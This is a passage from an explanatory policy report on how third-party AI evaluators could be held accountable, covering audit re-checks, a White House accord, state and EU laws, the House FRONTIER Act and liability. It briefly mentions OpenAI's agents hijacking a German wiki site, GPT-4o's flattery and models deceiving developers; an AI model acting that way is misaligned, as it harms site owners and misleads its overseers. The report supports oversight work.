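The Gujarat trial is a good argument against letting AI developers choose their evaluators. Paying evaluators from a central pool, as the trial did, would do less for an organisation like METR, which depends on developers for access rather than fees. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they refused an audit, yet about 30% filed no report in a given year. An assigned AI evaluator would also need a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw, and a proposed clearinghouse for AI auditors would have to address access as well as payment.

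Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, all trained to take the same measurements, while OpenAI's four assessors have quite different skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to get to know a client's books. Longer assignments would also make sense for AI evaluators, who need time to learn a company's training systems and logs.

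Re-checks also suit some judgements about AI. A second team can run the same test on the same version of a model, or read a random sample of the transcripts that a monitor passed. The results needn't match exactly. Pollution in Gujarat also varied between visits, but a pattern of many small errors in the convenient direction still exposed the auditors. An overseer with hundreds of AI test results could similarly look for scores that bunch just below a safety threshold. A single close judgement, such as Anthropic's over its acceleration threshold, can't show a pattern.

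But a re-check can't measure how tactful a reply really is, or establish that the risk of catastrophe is "low". Evaluators paid for accuracy would in effect be paid for agreeing with the re-checker, so they would learn to predict that person's opinion. Re-checkers from the same small field might also share the evaluator's blind spots, which is much less likely when the re-checker is an engineering college with its own measuring equipment.

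For such judgements, the PCAOB's approach is more useful than Gujarat's. Its inspectors ask whether an auditor had enough evidence for an opinion, which they can often judge without knowing whether the opinion was right. METR's May review of Anthropic took a similar approach, accepting a conclusion but not the evidence for it. Someone could review METR's November assessment in the same way, but only with access to the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

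## Which laws and proposals would hold evaluators to account?

METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted because Anthropic chose to give it access, and OpenAI's four assessors depend on similar private agreements. As of December 2026, most of the rules that could change this are voluntary promises or bills. The laws in force mainly require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, and let developers choose those evaluators.

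### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A developer should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

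The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

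| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards in place, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditor's job has also become vaguer. In September it was to assess whether the controls work, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety". An auditor that helps with the monitoring would later have to judge its own work.

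The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in quality, and one of them might hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from the stricter rules she wants, but she is right about the gap. OpenAI presented its pilot with embedded evaluators as part of meeting its obligations under the accord, even though one of those evaluators says the access falls short of its own standards.

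### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't explicitly require audits of how AI companies evaluate their models, according to Fortune (2026). Its accompanying code of practice says developers of models with "systemic risks" should give external evaluators free access for testing. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act either way.

The Act lets developers assess most "high-risk" AI systems themselves, so Fortune overstates the law when it writes that AI for high-risk uses, such as deciding on loans, must pass an external assessment before sale. The Act requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. These bodies need official approval, must be independent of the developer and must carry liability insurance. None of these rules applies to an organisation like METR when it tests a chatbot.

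California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by disclosing that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California law.

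By June 2026, Illinois lawmakers had passed SB 315, which differs from the laws in California and New York mainly by requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most lawmakers have concentrated on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and foreign rules, found four recurring measures, all of them duties of the developer. They include safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment.

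### An agenda from 2022

Researchers had asked for rules on auditors before ChatGPT existed. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They made six recommendations:

- Make the owners of AI systems undergo independent audits against clear standards.
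- Tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them.
- Require auditors' key findings to be open to peer review.
- Take real harm into account, with a standard way to report incidents.
- Involve the people most likely to suffer harm.
- Evaluate auditors formally, and perhaps accredit them.

The survey covered mostly people who worked on audits, so it shows what practitioners wanted but can't show whether the measures work. The agenda is still relevant, however. Current proposals develop the first and last recommendations in detail but do much less to involve people who might be harmed, probably because the proposals focus on catastrophes that could affect anyone.

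### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and use those fees to support new audit firms. The body would also assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could no longer shop for a lenient one, which was a central problem with Gujarat's pollution audits.

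The weakness of the clearinghouse is that developers opt in, so one that disliked its auditor could presumably leave. The government would have to offer something valuable in return for joining, such as access to federal contracts. The clearinghouse might also come under political pressure. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it wants Congress to have these agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing themselves. But an agency under political influence could also pressure the auditors it oversees. Critics of the board that inspects American accounting firms already suspect something like this.

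A smaller scheme, proposed in Tech Policy Press, needs no new law. An independent non-profit would run a pooled fund for assessments, with advice from industry and civil society. Having an independent administrator reduces the antitrust risk that competitors can face when they buy a service together. The scheme's precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran at first. Assessors would need strong internal security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), and the fund would approve their methods.

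A pooled fund makes an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. But if developers could still pick from the list of eligible assessors, the lenient ones would get more work. Requiring a track record also favours organisations that developers have already given access, and industry would help write the criteria.

Neither scheme needs to be expensive for the largest companies. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI takes six people four months, which comes to $800,000 at an assumed cost of $400,000 per person per year. Two such assessments a year at each of six developers would cost $9.6 million in total, or $1.6 million per developer. That is about 0.05% of the AI budget of a developer that spends $3.3 billion a year on AI. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 16% of it on a single assessment, which is why Desai warns against a process that only large firms can afford.

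### Who should qualify?

An accreditor checks that an evaluator is competent and impartial, usually against a written standard. In a 2024 report, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reported calls for accreditation of AI auditors and described a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts and the supply. Strict accreditation would worsen that shortage at first, but setting the standards low to avoid this would give weak evaluators an official credential.

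The accreditor would also need standards to test applicants against. Evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The evaluators' own written standard, AEF-1, already covers independence, though with loopholes. In 2026 the international network of government AI institutes also published best-practice guidance on evaluation, which is voluntary, but an accreditor could turn parts of it into requirements. Accountants are further along with commercial assessments. Desai describes a joint offering from their professional body, AICPA, and the standards company AIUC that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Such tests are more useful to a business that wants to buy an AI agent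 than for answering questions like whether a model is deceiving its developer.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes the much deeper audits described in *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes assurance levels that range from a time-limited check of one system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, and hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits if governments don't. Insurers could be effective because they lose money when an auditor is wrong, but they have little data for pricing a rare catastrophe.

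The most detailed licensing plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives, with the text dated 22 July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and has two levels of checking:

| | Compliance audit | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
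| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial stake in the developer, or the reverse | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding, and submit a plan covering its methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. In return, developers would have to give it access on request to unredacted records, systems and staff, including for models they use only internally. Today's evaluators have to negotiate for that access. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. If this had been law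 in November, Apollo would have had a much stronger position in its dispute with OpenAI.

But the developer would still choose and hire its own verifier. The bill sensibly forbids developers to tie a compliance auditor's pay to the result, but the auditor could still hope to be hired again. The bill and the clearinghouse would work better together, because the clearinghouse could assign verifiers neutrally and the bill could compel developers to accept them and give them access.

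Licensed verifiers would also have an extremely hard judgment to make, because the bill treats safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could examine the same evidence and disagree completely, since there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death.

The bill lets officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as technology changes, but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the rules will not cover some of those models.

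Under the version of California's SB 813 described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies could choose to be certified by an independent verification organisation and receive protection from some legal liability in return. The bill stalled in 2025. Its main backer, the non-profit Fathom, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government should set the safety outcomes and competing licensed organisations should verify them. Competition may lower prices and improve methods, but it could also reward the verifiers that grant certificates most easily, especially because certificates would bring liability protection. A regulator would have to inspect the verifiers closely to prevent this.

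### Who would inspect the evaluator?

Under the House bill, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. This resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, except that the assessments wouldn't be random or regular, and the bill doesn't require a different organisation to do them. A verifier could therefore re-check its own report. The regulations could easily close either gap.

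The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence, used obsolete methods or departed seriously from its plan. It would also have to do so if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. That exception gives verifiers a good reason to look for faults, but it also encourages them to recommend too many changes, because a longer list protects them better even though it is less useful to the developer.

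The bill would also let developers redact a public report only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and would require them to explain the redactions. If the US attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it and could read the full text. METR's readers had no such official to turn to in November. The public would still depend on the department's judgement, because the reports it receives would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

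This would give one part of the Commerce Department a lot of power. It would license verifiers, revoke licences and settle disputes over redactions, and the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge. A politically connected developer might find it easier to influence the under secretary than several separate verifiers. As a partial safeguard, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many licensed verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the industry. It would study the market as a whole, though, and wouldn't necessarily re-check any verifier's work.

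A public register is a much cheaper form of inspection, requiring little more than a website and a few staff. In its 2025 form, California's AB 1405, by Democratic assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that in June she and state senator Jerry McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, were amending their two bills to work together. Customers could use a register to see who had signed which kind of audit, but they couldn't judge from it whether the audit was any good, and people may mistake a place on the list for official approval. The register would be more informative if it included the results of independent quality reviews, which Desai also wants.

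### Should an evaluator pay for being wrong?

Legal liability would give evaluators a financial reason to be careful. NTIA suggested that independent evaluation may require exposing some people, perhaps auditors, to liability and protecting others from it. The House bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all liability. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, not just carelessness.

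The effect on incentives depends on how much a licence is worth. Suppose a thorough assessment costs $1 million more than a quick one and cuts the chance of missing a fault that would cause $1 billion in damage from 2% to 1%. The extra work prevents $10 million of damage on average, ten times what it costs. But a verifier that is immune from lawsuits risks only its licence. If the licence will earn it $20 million in future profits, being thorough saves the verifier only $200,000 on average. The licence would have to be worth more than $100 million for the thorough assessment to be profitable.

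Full liability wouldn't solve this on its own. A non-profit with $10 million can't pay more than that, so lawsuits would add only about $100,000 to its financial incentive to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to pay the whole $1 billion would charge a careless verifier more. But even a thorough verifier's fair premium would be at least $10 million, over twelve times the assumed cost of Apollo's assignment. Few evaluators would enter such a market unless developers paid the premiums, which is a good reason to limit liability for honest mistakes.

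The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but the fines in that section, up to $1 million a day for each violation, apply only to developers. A verifier that lied would risk losing its licence and perhaps prosecution under other laws. The fines should also apply to verifiers who knowingly mislead the government, since this would not penalise honest ones.

### Who may test without an invitation?

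All of these schemes deal with evaluators to whom a developer or the government has given access. Other researchers also find serious faults, as they did when OpenAI's agents hijacked the German wiki site. But developers' terms of service often forbid the kind of testing that reveals them, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Since a developer could otherwise reject its critics, the paper suggests letting independent bodies such as universities approve researchers. The main burden is the staff time needed to review applications and reports.

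A serious objection from developers is that someone who asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus may be testing its safeguards or trying to make the virus, and will claim to be a researcher either way. Approving researchers in advance helps, but it excludes people without a university or an established organisation behind them. Most faults are much less dangerous, so protection could reasonably cover anyone who avoids other users' data and gives the developer time to fix the problem. Companies that sign the EU code of practice already promise not to retaliate against external evaluators who test and publish responsibly.

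The House bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. Officials would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. The section that creates this channel doesn't protect people who broke a developer's terms to discover the incident they report.

### How far down do the rules reach?

Most of these measures apply only to the organisation that signs the report. The accord's auditor checks a company's controls, the clearinghouse would accredit audit firms, and a register would list them. None of these sets a standard for the paid raters or AI judges whose verdicts the report may rely on. Labour laws cover raters but don't set standards for their accuracy.

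The House bill goes a little further, because a subcontractor that does part of an assessment would have the same duties as the verifier, including the rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. If a verifier paid a data firm to have people score a model's replies, the firm would probably count as a subcontractor, and somebody would have to show that its raters were qualified. An AI judge isn't a subcontractor, but the verifier would have to describe the technologies and methods it uses in its licence application. Officials could then ask how often the judge approves wrong answers and whether it comes from the same model family as the system under test.

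The bill would provide less oversight of a developer's own raters and judges. A verifier could demand their records only if it reasonably needed them to assess catastrophic risks, which the bill defines with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as SB 53. A biased reward model that hid signs of deception might justify such a demand, but the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o probably would not.

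The Commerce Department could extend the bill's reach without another vote in Congress, since it would set the minimum requirements for every assessment. It could require verifiers to report who or what made each important judgement, with error rates where they exist. It could also require developers to keep individual votes, dated guidelines and the exact version of each AI judge. Storing these records would cost developers little, and they would probably object more to letting outsiders read them.
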